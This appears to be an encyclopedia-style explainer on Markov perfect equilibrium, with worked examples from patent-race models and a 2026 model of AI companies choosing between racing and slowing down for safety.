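# Markov perfect equilibrium in models of AI races

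## What a Markov perfect equilibrium is

A Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists use it to predict how rivals behave over time when each bases its choices only on the present situation. They developed it to study competition between firms, including research races in which the first to finish wins a prize, and in 2026 they applied it to AI companies choosing between speed and restraint.

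Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) builds on a model from Shapley (1953), *Stochastic Games*, which described games that move from one situation to another as the players act. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call this the first general dynamic model of a game. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole introduced MPE in two 1988 papers on duopoly, a market with two sellers. In their models, the firms take turns, and each responds to its rival's current price or quantity.

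### Two laboratories

Suppose that two laboratories are after the same discovery. Every month each decides how hard to work, without seeing what the other has decided for that month. Harder work costs more and makes progress likelier. The *state* consists of the facts about the present that still affect future payoffs, here the progress each laboratory has made. A *Markov strategy* is a rule that picks an action from the state alone, such as "work flat out when level, ease off when two steps ahead". A rule like "work flat out if they poached our staff last year" does not qualify, unless the poaching still affects what either laboratory can do. (Some authors let a Markov strategy depend on the calendar date as well, and call it *stationary* when it does not.)

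A laboratory's *value function* gives its expected future payoff from each state when both laboratories follow given strategies. Two Markov strategies form an MPE if neither laboratory could raise its value in any state by switching to another strategy. This condition also applies to states that the laboratories would never reach if they kept to their strategies.

The general form of this situation is a *stochastic game*, or Markov game. It has a set of states, and in each state s every player i has a set of possible actions. When the players choose the actions a, player i receives a payoff uᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to the next state s′ with a transition probability q(s′ | s, a). A discount factor δ, at least 0 and below 1, sets the worth of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now. With two players, write σⱼ for the rival's Markov strategy. In an MPE each player's value satisfies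 the Bellman equation

Vᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of { uᵢ(s, aᵢ, σⱼ(s)) + δ · Σ q(s′ | s, aᵢ, σⱼ(s)) · Vᵢ(s′) }

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The first term in the braces is the payoff now. The second is the discounted average value of wherever the game goes next. If the rival randomizes, both terms are averages over the rival's possible actions. The player's own strategy has to choose an action that attains the maximum.

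For example, suppose both laboratories are one step from finishing. A month of work costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2, while a month of rest costs nothing and never succeeds. Whoever finishes first gets 10 and the other gets nothing; if they finish together, each gets 5. Let δ be 0.9. If both work, a laboratory finishes alone with probability 1/4 and together with its rival with probability 1/4. With probability 1/4 neither finishes, and they face the same state again. The equation is then V = −1 + 10/4 + 5/4 + 0.9V/4, which gives V ≈ 3.55. A laboratory that rested for a month and then went back to work would expect only 0.9 × 3.55 / 2, or about 1.60. Each laboratory therefore does better by working when the other works, so both working is an MPE.

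Doraszelski and Escobar (2010) build their analysis on this kind of check in *A theory of regular Markov perfect equilibria in dynamic stochastic games*. Once the values of continued play are fixed, each state is an ordinary one-shot game whose payoffs are given by the expression in braces. In an MPE the players' actions form a Nash equilibrium of that game, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own action. But the values aren't known in advance, because they depend on the strategies in all the states that may follow, and those strategies depend on the values.

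As Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2014) point out in *Recursive Lexicographical Search*, a player whose rivals all use Markov strategies can always find a best reply that is itself Markov. A laboratory therefore gains no advantage from keeping a full record of the past if its rivals look only at the current state. Although the strategies that make up an MPE must be Markov, the equilibrium withstands deviations of every kind, including those that depend on history.

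### Where the state comes from

In the laboratory example, the modeller decided what counted as the state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, observed that researchers had usually done the same, case by case, and showed how to derive the state from the game instead.

Maskin and Tirole start from histories, the complete records of what every player has done so far, and sort them into groups. A sorting is consistent if, whenever the other players' strategies ignore the differences between histories in the same group, each player ranks the possible plans for the rest of the game in the same way after every history in that group. That player then has no reason to attend to the differences either. Putting each history in its own group is always consistent, but useless. Maskin and Tirole proved that there is exactly one coarsest consistent sorting, the one with the broadest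 groups, and they define its groups as the states. Intuitively, it is unique because the less the other players keep track of, the less any one player needs to, so two different consistent sortings can always be combined into a coarser consistent one. Their proof covers games with finitely many actions. Greinecker (2009), in *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces*, extended it to games with infinitely many.

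For a broad class of games a comparison of payoffs does the sorting. Take two histories h and h′ that leave the same actions open. They belong to the same state if, for every player i and every course of future play f,

uᵢ(h′, f) = α · uᵢ(h, f) + β

where α is a positive number and β may depend on what the other players do in the current period, but not on anything i does. Rescaling and shifting payoffs in this way leaves a player's ranking of plans untouched. Suppose that a laboratory could have reached its present position cheaply or at great expense. The money is gone in either case. It lowers the laboratory's total payoff by a fixed amount, so the two histories fall into one state. If the laboratory borrowed the money and the debt now limits its hiring, they do not.

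Under this definition, a minute change in payoffs can determine whether a past event belongs to the state, an awkward feature that Maskin and Tirole themselves discuss. If the laboratories' costs differed by a fraction of a cent depending on which of them hired first, then who hired first would belong to the state, and strategies could depend on it to any degree. For typical payoffs, no two histories are exactly equivalent, so the Markov restriction excludes nothing.

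Their answer is the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. When a past event matters only slightly in a game, one should look for equilibria close to an MPE of the simpler game in which it does not matter at all. Their robustness theorem shows that such equilibria generally exist. For almost all games with a finite horizon and a given division into states, there are finitely many MPEs, and every game with slightly different payoffs has an MPE near each of them. The exceptions are knife-edge cases, such as their counterexample, in which a second mover is exactly indifferent between two replies. There, even a slight preference for answering the two opening moves differently reverses the first mover's choice. Doraszelski and Escobar later proved a similar result for infinite-horizon games with finitely many states and actions.

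The theorem shows that the sensible equilibria survive a small change in payoffs, but it does not rule out other equilibria of the altered game in which that trivial difference has huge consequences. Only the principle excludes those, so a reader who rejects the principle can still accept them.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates what the restriction rules out. Two players choose in each period whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. These payoffs are the same in every period regardless of past play, so the game has only one state and a Markov strategy cannot respond to earlier actions. An action today therefore cannot change anyone's behaviour tomorrow, and the future term in the Bellman equation is the same whatever a player does now. In the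 current period, defecting gives a player 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector, so the only MPE is for both to defect every time.

A *subgame perfect equilibrium* (SPE) lets strategies depend on the whole history and requires that no player can gain by deviating after any history. This rules out empty threats, since a player must be willing to carry out a punishment when the time comes. Every MPE is also an SPE, but many SPEs are not Markov. In one of them, both players use the *grim trigger*, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in each later period, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is worth at least as much whenever δ is 1/2 or more. The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to someone who will always defect.

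So sufficiently patient players can cooperate indefinitely in an SPE, but they never cooperate in the MPE of the same game. Permanent defection is also an SPE, however, so the concept gives no reason to expect cooperation rather than defection.

Markov players can cooperate if their actions affect the state. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2012), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games*, describe a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns, so the state when a player moves is the rival's last action, which is still in force. Mutual cooperation pays each player 10, a defector facing a cooperator gets 20 and inflicts a loss of 20, and mutual defection pays nothing. "Cooperate if the rival is cooperating, defect if the rival is defecting" is an MPE when the discount factor δ lies between 1/2 and 2/3. Less patient players would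 defect against a cooperator to get the 20. If players were more patient, they would rather absorb one period's loss to restore cooperation than punish a defector, so the threat that sustains cooperation would not be credible. Permanent punishment for any deviation has no such upper limit on δ. It can also support a pattern that no MPE of this game produces, in which the two players settle on different forms of cooperation.

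### The case for the restriction and its cost

Maskin and Tirole defend Markov strategies partly on practical grounds. The strategies involve few variables, which makes a model easier to simulate and to estimate from data, and the restriction often reduces a great many equilibria to a few. Applied economists have largely followed them; *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) adopts MPE, noting only that the literature does so. Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov behaviour is the simplest that is consistent with rationality. Markov strategies don't require players to respond to a past event only because others do, as each player does with an old defection under a grim trigger.

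Bhaskar and colleagues look for a stronger reason than convenience to believe the predictions of Markov perfect equilibrium. They start from the observations that payoffs usually have a small private component that rivals cannot see, and that many players do not know the distant past. In their leading example, a chain store meets a new potential competitor each period, and each newcomer sees only what happened in the period before. Without private shocks, there are equilibria in which the store fights half of all entrants at random. This leaves newcomers indifferent between entering and staying out, so they can stay out as long as the store did not accommodate an entrant in the previous period.

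A small random shock to each payoff destroys this arrangement because players are then almost never indifferent between their actions. The next newcomer will not see anything from before the current period, so the store has no reason to let earlier events affect its choice. The current newcomer therefore has no reason to react to them. If the shocks are small enough, the only remaining outcome is entry and accommodation in every period, which is the Markov outcome. The general proof is similar. A player who reacts to an event that no longer affects payoffs must expect someone else to react to it later, and so on without end. This requires at least two players with unlimited memory, so if at most one player has it, only Markov equilibria remain once the shocks are added.

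This is the best argument for MPE, but it works only if players move one at a time. When two players move at once, each can react to an old event because the other is reacting to it at the same time. One example is the rule "cooperate if both cooperated last period, otherwise defect" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This rule, a close relative of the grim trigger, needs only one period of memory. With δ above 1/2, each player strictly prefers to follow it, so sufficiently small shocks don't change their behaviour. The two laboratories also choose simultaneously, so this argument is no reason to expect Markov behaviour from them.

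Ariel Rubinstein raised a different objection, which Maskin and Tirole quote. In his example, a bargainer's strategy is always to demand 50% of a surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% for 17 rounds. Under a stationary strategy, the other side must still expect a demand of 50% in round 18, though real people would have learned something by then. Maskin and Tirole reply that Rubinstein is describing a game in which the players are unsure of each other's preferences. Such a game calls for a version of MPE in which players hold beliefs about their rivals and update them based on the rivals' behaviour. That seems right, but it means that plain MPE suits only situations in which the rivals already understand each other's aims.

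The main drawback of an MPE is that it limits punishment for past conduct. If two AI companies agreed to restrain themselves, neither could threaten to abandon restraint for good once the other cheated, unless the cheating changed the state. Cooperation may therefore still be possible when an analysis finds none among Markov players. Any cooperation it does find doesn't depend on the companies remembering who broke a promise.

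### Existence and number of equilibria

An MPE exists in every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1, if players may randomize. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces this result from Shapley's proof for two players with exactly opposed interests to A. M. Fink's general proof of 1964, and shows that computing even an approximate MPE is hard in general. An MPE may not exist when there is a continuum of states. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2013) discusses a counterexample and gives conditions on the transition probabilities that guarantee an MPE.

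Uniqueness is much rarer. Haller and Lagunoff (1999), in *Genericity and Markovian Behavior in Stochastic Games*, proved that almost all games with finitely many states have a finite number of MPEs, but that number can be very large. Iskhakov and colleagues studied two firms that compete on price and decide each period whether to buy the latest cost-cutting technology. Even with a coarse grid of possible costs, they found hundreds of millions of MPEs. The investment decision at each stage typically has one, three or five equilibria, and the number of possible combinations multiplies across stages. When the firms moved alternately and the technology improved every period with certainty, the game had exactly one MPE. A modest assumption about the order of moves can therefore determine whether MPE gives a definite prediction. Where several equilibria remain, the modeller has to justify choosing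 among them.

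## Harris and Vickers's race: how effort depends on the lead

In the 1980s the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers asked whether a firm far behind in a patent race would see no point in trying hard, allowing the leader to ease off too. They studied races with no randomness and races in which effort brings only a chance of progress. In all of them the winner takes the prize, and speed carries no risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

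### The race without chance

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two players who take turns spending money to advance towards a finishing line. Each player can see the other's position, and neither can recover the money it spends. Harris and Vickers found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

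*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a doctoral thesis that includes this joint work, explains why a lead can make a rival give up. If one player is so well placed that it would outdo any effort the other could reasonably make, the other quits at once to avoid wasting money, and the leader proceeds at its own pace. If neither player starts that far ahead, whoever moves first jumps to a position that is far enough ahead, and the rival then quits. A player further from the finish line can still have the advantage if it values the prize more, is more patient or can make progress more cheaply.

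Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, had already described races in which the slightest lead is decisive. They also showed that a small lead need not decide the race if the follower can leapfrog the leader. In one of their models, leapfrogging is possible because firms learn about each other's research only after a delay. As the delay approaches zero, the slightest lead becomes decisive again.

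### The tug-of-war

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, added chance to the race. Their main model is one-dimensional, with the state given by a single number, the gap between the players. As in a tug-of-war, a player wins by getting a set number of stages ahead. They showed that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes.

An early version of this model, which Vickers had solved in the thesis, shows how strong the effect can be. Each player chooses an effort rate x, which is also its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of completing the next stage. Effort costs ½x² per unit of time, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The players do not discount the future. Time already spent on an unfinished stage doesn't bring its completion any closer, so the state need not record it.

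Set the prize at 1, let V(n) be the value of being n stages ahead, and let y be the rival's effort. Then

V(n) = max over x of { [x · V(n + 1) + y · V(n − 1) − ½x²] / (x + y) }

The player completes the next stage first with probability x/(x + y). The expected wait until someone completes a stage is 1/(x + y), so the last term is the expected cost of effort during that wait. The player's best effort is x = V(n + 1) − V(n), the amount one more stage would add to the player's value. Players therefore work hard when completing one more stage would greatly improve their prospects.

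Solving for all the gaps together gives an effort of x(0) / 2^(n(n − 1)/2), where n is the player's lead in stages, negative if the player is behind. If victory requires a lead of many stages, x(0) is about 0.305, and each player works at this rate when they are level. A player who gets one stage ahead continues at that rate, while the follower drops to 0.152. At a gap of two the efforts are 0.152 and 0.038, and at a gap of three they are 0.038 and 0.005. The leader works two, four and then eight times as hard as the follower. At these rates, a player one stage ahead wins about 80% of the time, and a player two ahead about 96%. The follower always makes some effort, unlike the loser in the race without chance.

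### The race to a finishing line

Vickers acknowledged that few real competitions are tugs-of-war. In the other 1987 model, the first player to complete a set number of stages wins. The state is two-dimensional because it consists of the number of stages each player has left. Harris and Vickers obtained the same results in this model only under certain conditions.

The thesis also contains an early version of this model, with the same costs and again no discounting. Vickers computed the equilibrium efforts for up to three stages. With the prize set at 1, they are as follows.

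| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1, 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1, 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2, 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2, 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 3, 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 |

The leader works harder than the follower in every uneven state. But effort now depends on the distance to the finish as well as on the gap, and the two can have opposite effects. When both players have two stages left and one completes a stage, that player's effort rises slightly, from 0.359 to 0.378, although a gap has opened. Their combined effort still falls, because the follower's effort drops by more. A leader can also work harder when the finish is farther away, if the rival is closer. A leader's effort is 0.308 with two stages left and a rival one stage behind, but 0.170 with one stage left and a rival two stages behind.

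Vickers did not claim these numbers were general, but other economists have found the same pattern in related models. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that in a two-stage race the leader does more research than the follower, and that both speed up if the follower catches up. Cao (2014), in *Racing under uncertainty*, extended the finding to a wider class of cost functions, in a model that also lets the players differ.

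### Why the follower loses heart

When a gap opens between the players, effort falls, especially the follower's. Economists call this the *discouragement effect*. A smaller race, which is not one of Harris and Vickers's own models, illustrates where it comes from. The first player to win two stages gets a prize of 1. In each stage, both players spend simultaneously, and a player's chance of winning the stage is its share of the total spending. Each unit of effort costs 1, and there is no discounting.

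A player's *stake* in a stage is the difference between what it can expect after winning the stage and what it can expect after losing it. A player with stake A who spends x against a rival's y gains A · x/(x + y) − x on average, compared with losing the stage for free. This is greatest when A · y/(x + y)² = 1. The rival, with stake B, faces the same condition with the roles reversed. Together the two conditions give

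x = A²B / (A + B)² and y = AB² / (A + B)²

so the first player wins the stage with probability A/(A + B).

Backward induction starts at the end of the race. When each player has one stage left, whoever wins the next stage wins the race, so each player has a stake of 1 and spends 0.25. Each wins half the time, so this state is worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 to each player.

At a score of 1–0, the leader gets the prize of 1 if it wins the next stage. If it loses, the score becomes 1–1, which is worth 0.25, so its stake is 0.75. The follower gets 0.25 by drawing level and nothing by losing, so its stake is 0.25. The leader therefore spends about 0.141 and the follower about 0.047, and the leader wins the stage three times out of four. The leader's position is worth about 0.672 and the follower's about 0.016.

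At 0–0, each player's stake is 0.672 − 0.016, or about 0.656, and each spends about 0.164. The winner of the first stage goes on to win the prize with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

The stakes at 1–0 are unequal, and the follower is discouraged, because the players spend 0.5 between them at 1–1, half the value of the prize. A leader who wins at 1–0 avoids that spending, whereas a follower who wins has to go through it. If a free coin toss settled the race at 1–1, a tie would be worth 0.5 to each player. Both stakes at 1–0 would then be 0.5, and the follower would spend as much as the leader.

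Rasmusen's *A Theory of Rivalry* (1989) gives the same explanation for a model in which two players compete for the lead over a fixed number of periods. The leader works harder than the follower in every period except the last, when their efforts are equal because there is no later fight to avoid.

### What people do in the laboratory

Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the race to a finishing line in a laboratory experiment. As in the model, investment gave participants only a chance of progress, and they could change it during the race. Tied competitors invested more when they were nearer the end, as the theory predicts. But participants generally invested more as they progressed, for reasons Zizzo could not explain, and this tendency alone could have produced the result. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs*, showed that even a firm with no rival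 raises its spending as it nears completion of a project of known difficulty, if it discounts the future.

The predictions about the gap did worse. Leaders did not invest more than followers, unless the followers were a long way behind. Investment mostly did not change with the gap as predicted, and a widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support. Even that seems too favorable, since the response to the gap is central to the theory.

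A more recent experiment, reported in Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025), found more support for the idea of discouragement. In each of eight sessions, randomly matched, anonymous pairs played ten races. Participants chose zero, low or high effort in each round, and effort always led to progress. If both made an effort, each also gained one extra point of knowledge from the other. In the MPE of this game, players who are level both choose high effort, but once the gap reaches two points, the follower stops and the leader chooses low effort.

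Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Play moved closer to the equilibrium in the second half of the sessions. But participants still wasted resources in races with an unequal start, where the equilibrium predicts no waste. The experiment tested a model derived from Fudenberg and colleagues' race, not the 1987 model, so it does not overturn Zizzo's result. It suggests that people respond to a lead much as the theory predicts when progress is certain and they have time to learn.

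### When followers fight on

Zizzo's participants may have misjudged their position. But in other races it is rational for a follower to keep investing, and small changes to the rules can be enough to make it so.

One such change is to reward each stage. Konrad and Kovenock studied a race to a finishing line with a prize for each stage as well as for overall victory. In that race, even a large lead does not fully discourage the follower, and any possible score can occur. Their earlier paper, *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (2005), made discouragement more extreme by removing chance from the tug-of-war, so that the higher spender in each battle is sure to win it. In the MPE, effort concentrates in at most two neighbouring states. When evenly matched players meet in a deciding battle, they spend on average as much as they can expect to win, so a tie is worth nothing and a follower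 has no reason to fight for one.

Suppose that every stage win in the small race above pays 0.25 on top of the final prize. At 1–0 the follower's stake rises from 0.25 to about 0.56, because winning the stage earns it the stage prize even if it later loses the race. Its spending almost triples, from 0.047 to 0.132, and its chance of winning the stage rises from 25% to 37.5%.

Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, changed the role of past work. In the 1987 models a firm's earlier effort counts only if it completed a stage. Doraszelski's two firms race for a single discovery and build up knowledge along the way. A firm with current effort u and a stock of knowledge z makes the discovery at a hazard rate of

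λu + γz^ψ

where λ and γ measure how much present and past effort contribute, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as the stock grows. The stock can also shrink, for example when experienced staff leave.

If γ is zero, past work is irrelevant and neither firm responds to it. If γ is positive, a firm with a large stock has a good chance of success even when it does little today, so it tends to cut back. The follower has a smaller stock to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader. The assumption that past effort keeps raising the chance of discovery reverses the result. Even with this assumption, the follower may work less than the leader early in the race if knowledge becomes more useful as it accumulates (ψ above 1).

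The equations have no exact solution, so Doraszelski solved them numerically. The pattern fits some real cases. When the chip maker Transmeta unveiled a processor that used very little power in 2000, Intel promised to match it the following year. Doraszelski also cites several empirical studies in which firms that were behind tried to catch up.

In Hörner (2004), *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, two firms innovate repeatedly in a race with no finishing line, and the state is the difference between their numbers of innovations. In the model's Markov perfect equilibria, a firm invests when it is well ahead, to put its lead out of reach, and also when it is behind, to regain the lead or keep the gap from growing. Competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. Because the race never ends, a firm that has fallen behind can still benefit from taking the lead later.

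*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) points out that small changes in the parameters determine whether the equilibrium has lasting competition or an entrenched leader. When people played these races in an experiment, their strategies changed far less than the theory requires, and in most versions of the game one side tended to settle into a lasting lead. According to Kassab and Xie, a version of MPE in which players make errors fitted the behaviour much better. These results support using the state to predict what people do, but count against relying on the exact equilibrium.

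### Leads in AI

The same question arises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses simulations to examine when an early lead in AGI lasts. In some, rivals catch up because technology spreads or because the leader cannot expand its capital quickly. In others, feedback passes a critical threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme economic dominance. This feedback can arise without AI that improves itself. For example, the leader may use data gathered from its current systems in use to improve the next ones, or spend its profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot match.

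RAND attributes these outcomes to economic feedback and does not present them as an equilibrium in which leader and follower each respond optimally to the other, so the simulations do not test the discouragement effect. They do indicate that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. Whether the follower would choose to act depends on what catching up would be worth after subtracting the cost of the competition that follows.

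## Fudenberg and Koh's AI race: when rivals slow down for safety

In Harris and Vickers's races, speed costs money but endangers nobody. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, added a danger that both competitors share. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. The usual objection is that a company that slows down lets a rival press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh asked when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

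### The model

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps its capability, and it can restart at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can occur, and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate rises or stays the same as the firm gets further above the threshold. The risk comes from having the capability, so it continues during a pause until the threshold rises to the firm's level.

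Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, with α greater than β. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount the future at a rate r, which must exceed α − β to keep payoffs finite. The state consists of the two capabilities and the threshold, and both firms can see all three.

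Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means keeping to the threshold by moving at speed g. Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If they pace forever, their profits grow at g(α − β) without risk. Per unit of current profit, this is worth

P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

to each firm. If both race forever under a constant hazard λ, profits grow at the faster rate α − β but may end at any moment, and each firm gets

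R = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ]

When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Racing and pacing as equilibria

Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed in every state. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on who is ahead. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then pace along it. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until the threshold catches up, and if they are far above it, they race. A follower always races. Given this, the leader chooses its best response, which may be to slow down while the follower catches up, to race a little further before slowing down, or never to slow down. This nearly reverses the discouragement effect. The follower has no reason to ease off, because effort is free and only the leader's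 capability determines the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh proved that two cutoffs for the effective hazard determine which strategies form an MPE:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an MPE, and in no MPE do level firms on the threshold pace forever.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both MPEs.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an MPE and racing is not.

The lower cutoff comes from the profit a firm can guarantee itself. If a firm leaves the threshold and races, its rival can go no faster, so the rival can neither overtake it nor add to the risk. The worst the rival can do to the firm's profit is keep level, so the firm gets at least R. The firms therefore cannot sustain pacing if R exceeds P.

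The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader on the threshold whose rival will race no matter what. While the leader paces, it avoids all risk but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it does better by slowing down if the hazard it avoids is larger than (1 − g)α. β does not affect the comparison because the rival's speed is the same either way.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Pacing together is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4, and racing together is worth 1/(2 + λ). A leader that paced forever while its rival raced and never caught up would get 1/(r + β − gα) = 0.333.

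| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Leader paces alone | Which is an MPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.333 | Racing only |
| 0.8 | 0.400 | 0.357 | 0.333 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.333 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.8, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring this about alone. Suppose the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and paces until the follower draws level, which takes 0.2 units of time. If the follower then paces too, the slowdown is worth 0.370 to the leader, compared with 0.357 from racing at once. If the follower keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.346. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do, and Markov perfect equilibrium does not determine which expectation will prevail.

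At a hazard of 1.2, the theorem rules out an MPE in which firms race in every state, because a leader would want to slow down. But level firms that both race stay level, so neither becomes the leader, and if one slowed alone, the other would still advance the frontier. The theorem therefore does not rule out every MPE in which level firms race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the risk of catastrophe, whatever its size, does not deter any player, because it enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when they deploy. This model and Fudenberg and Koh's differ on whether a player's own restraint changes the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it does if the player is ahead or if its rival responds by slowing down as well.

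### When pacing comes too late

Even firms that follow the pacing strategy may race forever, depending on where they start. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, level firms wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.05 above the threshold. Racing takes them that far in a tenth of a unit of time. Beyond that point, waiting would mean too much lost growth and too much exposure to disaster. At a hazard of 1.2, the limit is about 0.09.

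A large lead also discourages restraint. At a hazard of 0.8, a leader on the threshold paces only if its lead is below about 0.17. With a larger lead, it would wait too long for the follower and lose too much of its advantage before the two could pace together. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold paces whatever its lead.

### Faster progress in safety

Faster safety progress (a higher g) has two effects. Racing firms move away from the threshold more slowly, which makes racing safer. But pacing firms can also grow faster, so racing offers less of an advantage. Fudenberg and Koh showed that the second effect is at least as strong as the first if each further step above the threshold adds no more to the hazard than the last. In that case, a higher g favours pacing.

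Whether it can eliminate racing depends on how the risk begins. If the hazard jumps to a fixed level as soon as the leader crosses the threshold, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1. In the example, with a hazard of 0.8, racing stops being an MPE once g exceeds 0.6.

If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the extra growth and the extra danger from racing shrink together as g approaches 1. With the same α, β and r, racing remains an MPE for every g below 1 as long as the hazard rises by no more than 4 per unit of distance. If it rises by less than 2, pacing never becomes an MPE. Firms may thus still have an incentive to race even when safety research almost keeps up with development.

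### What memory adds

Fudenberg and Koh proved that, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, level firms on the threshold can pace forever in an SPE exactly when P is at least R. This is also the condition for pacing in Markov strategies, so the ability to punish past conduct does not help these firms sustain permanent pacing.

This is again because a firm can always secure R by racing, so no threat of punishment can hold it to a plan worth less. At a hazard of 0.8, the firms can sustain pacing with a grim trigger, under which both race forever if either departs from the path. At 0.3 the grim trigger fails, because a firm that deviates gets 0.435 even if the punishment follows immediately. The Markov version needs no punishment because racing changes the state. A firm that deviates ends up above the threshold, where it is exposed to disaster while its rival follows at full speed.

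A low hazard does not by itself force firms with memory to race, since they might settle on something other than permanent pacing. Fudenberg and Koh rule out every alternative to perpetual racing only if, in addition,

r + λ > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

In the example, the right side is 5, so at a hazard of 0.3 the discount rate would have to exceed 4.7 rather than equal 3.

Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date in every subgame perfect equilibrium, provided that r exceeds α and g exceeds one half. When one firm pauses, its rival loses less ground by waiting for safety. Because the rival also wants to survive, this protects the firm that paused, which can therefore sometimes count on a payoff above R. Knowing this, the rival can count on a higher payoff at an earlier stage, and the same reasoning applies to each stage before that. A path with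 too much risk could not give both firms these guaranteed payoffs, so it cannot be an equilibrium.

In some cases memory makes both firms better off than pacing, but the outcome is less safe. Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard is constant and r + λ is below α, the firms can take turns racing, with any departure from the schedule setting off permanent racing by both. With α = 2, β = 1.5, g = 0.5, r = 1 and a hazard of 0.5, taking turns gives each firm more than 2, compared with 1.33 from pacing. But the first turn already takes the frontier above the threshold, so the firms are cooperating in accepting a danger that pacing would have avoided. The model includes only their lost profits, not the harm to anyone else.

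A player could also punish a rival by means other than racing. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, and by the AI Futures Project, to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. Their model does not include this option.

### Hidden progress

So far, each firm has seen its rival's capability immediately. But AI companies develop models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag L between building a capability and deploying it. A capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when it is deployed. This assumption leaves out any danger from models that a company uses only internally.

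A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing now gains a head start of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. In the example with a hazard of 0.8, the switch is worth

B(L) = 0.435 − 0.078 · exp(−2.3L)

With no lag, deviating yields 0.357, well below the 0.4 from pacing. The two payoffs are equal at a lag of about 0.35, and beyond that no Nash equilibrium sustains pacing. By then the deviator has a lead of about 0.17, which it keeps even if its rival races from that point on. This lead makes its profit about 19% higher than if it and its rival were level.

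The time unit is arbitrary. If r = 3 meant a discount rate of 30% a year, one unit would be ten years, the hazard would be 8% a year and the critical lag would be about three and a half years. Real companies disclose faster than that, but the critical lag depends entirely on invented parameters.

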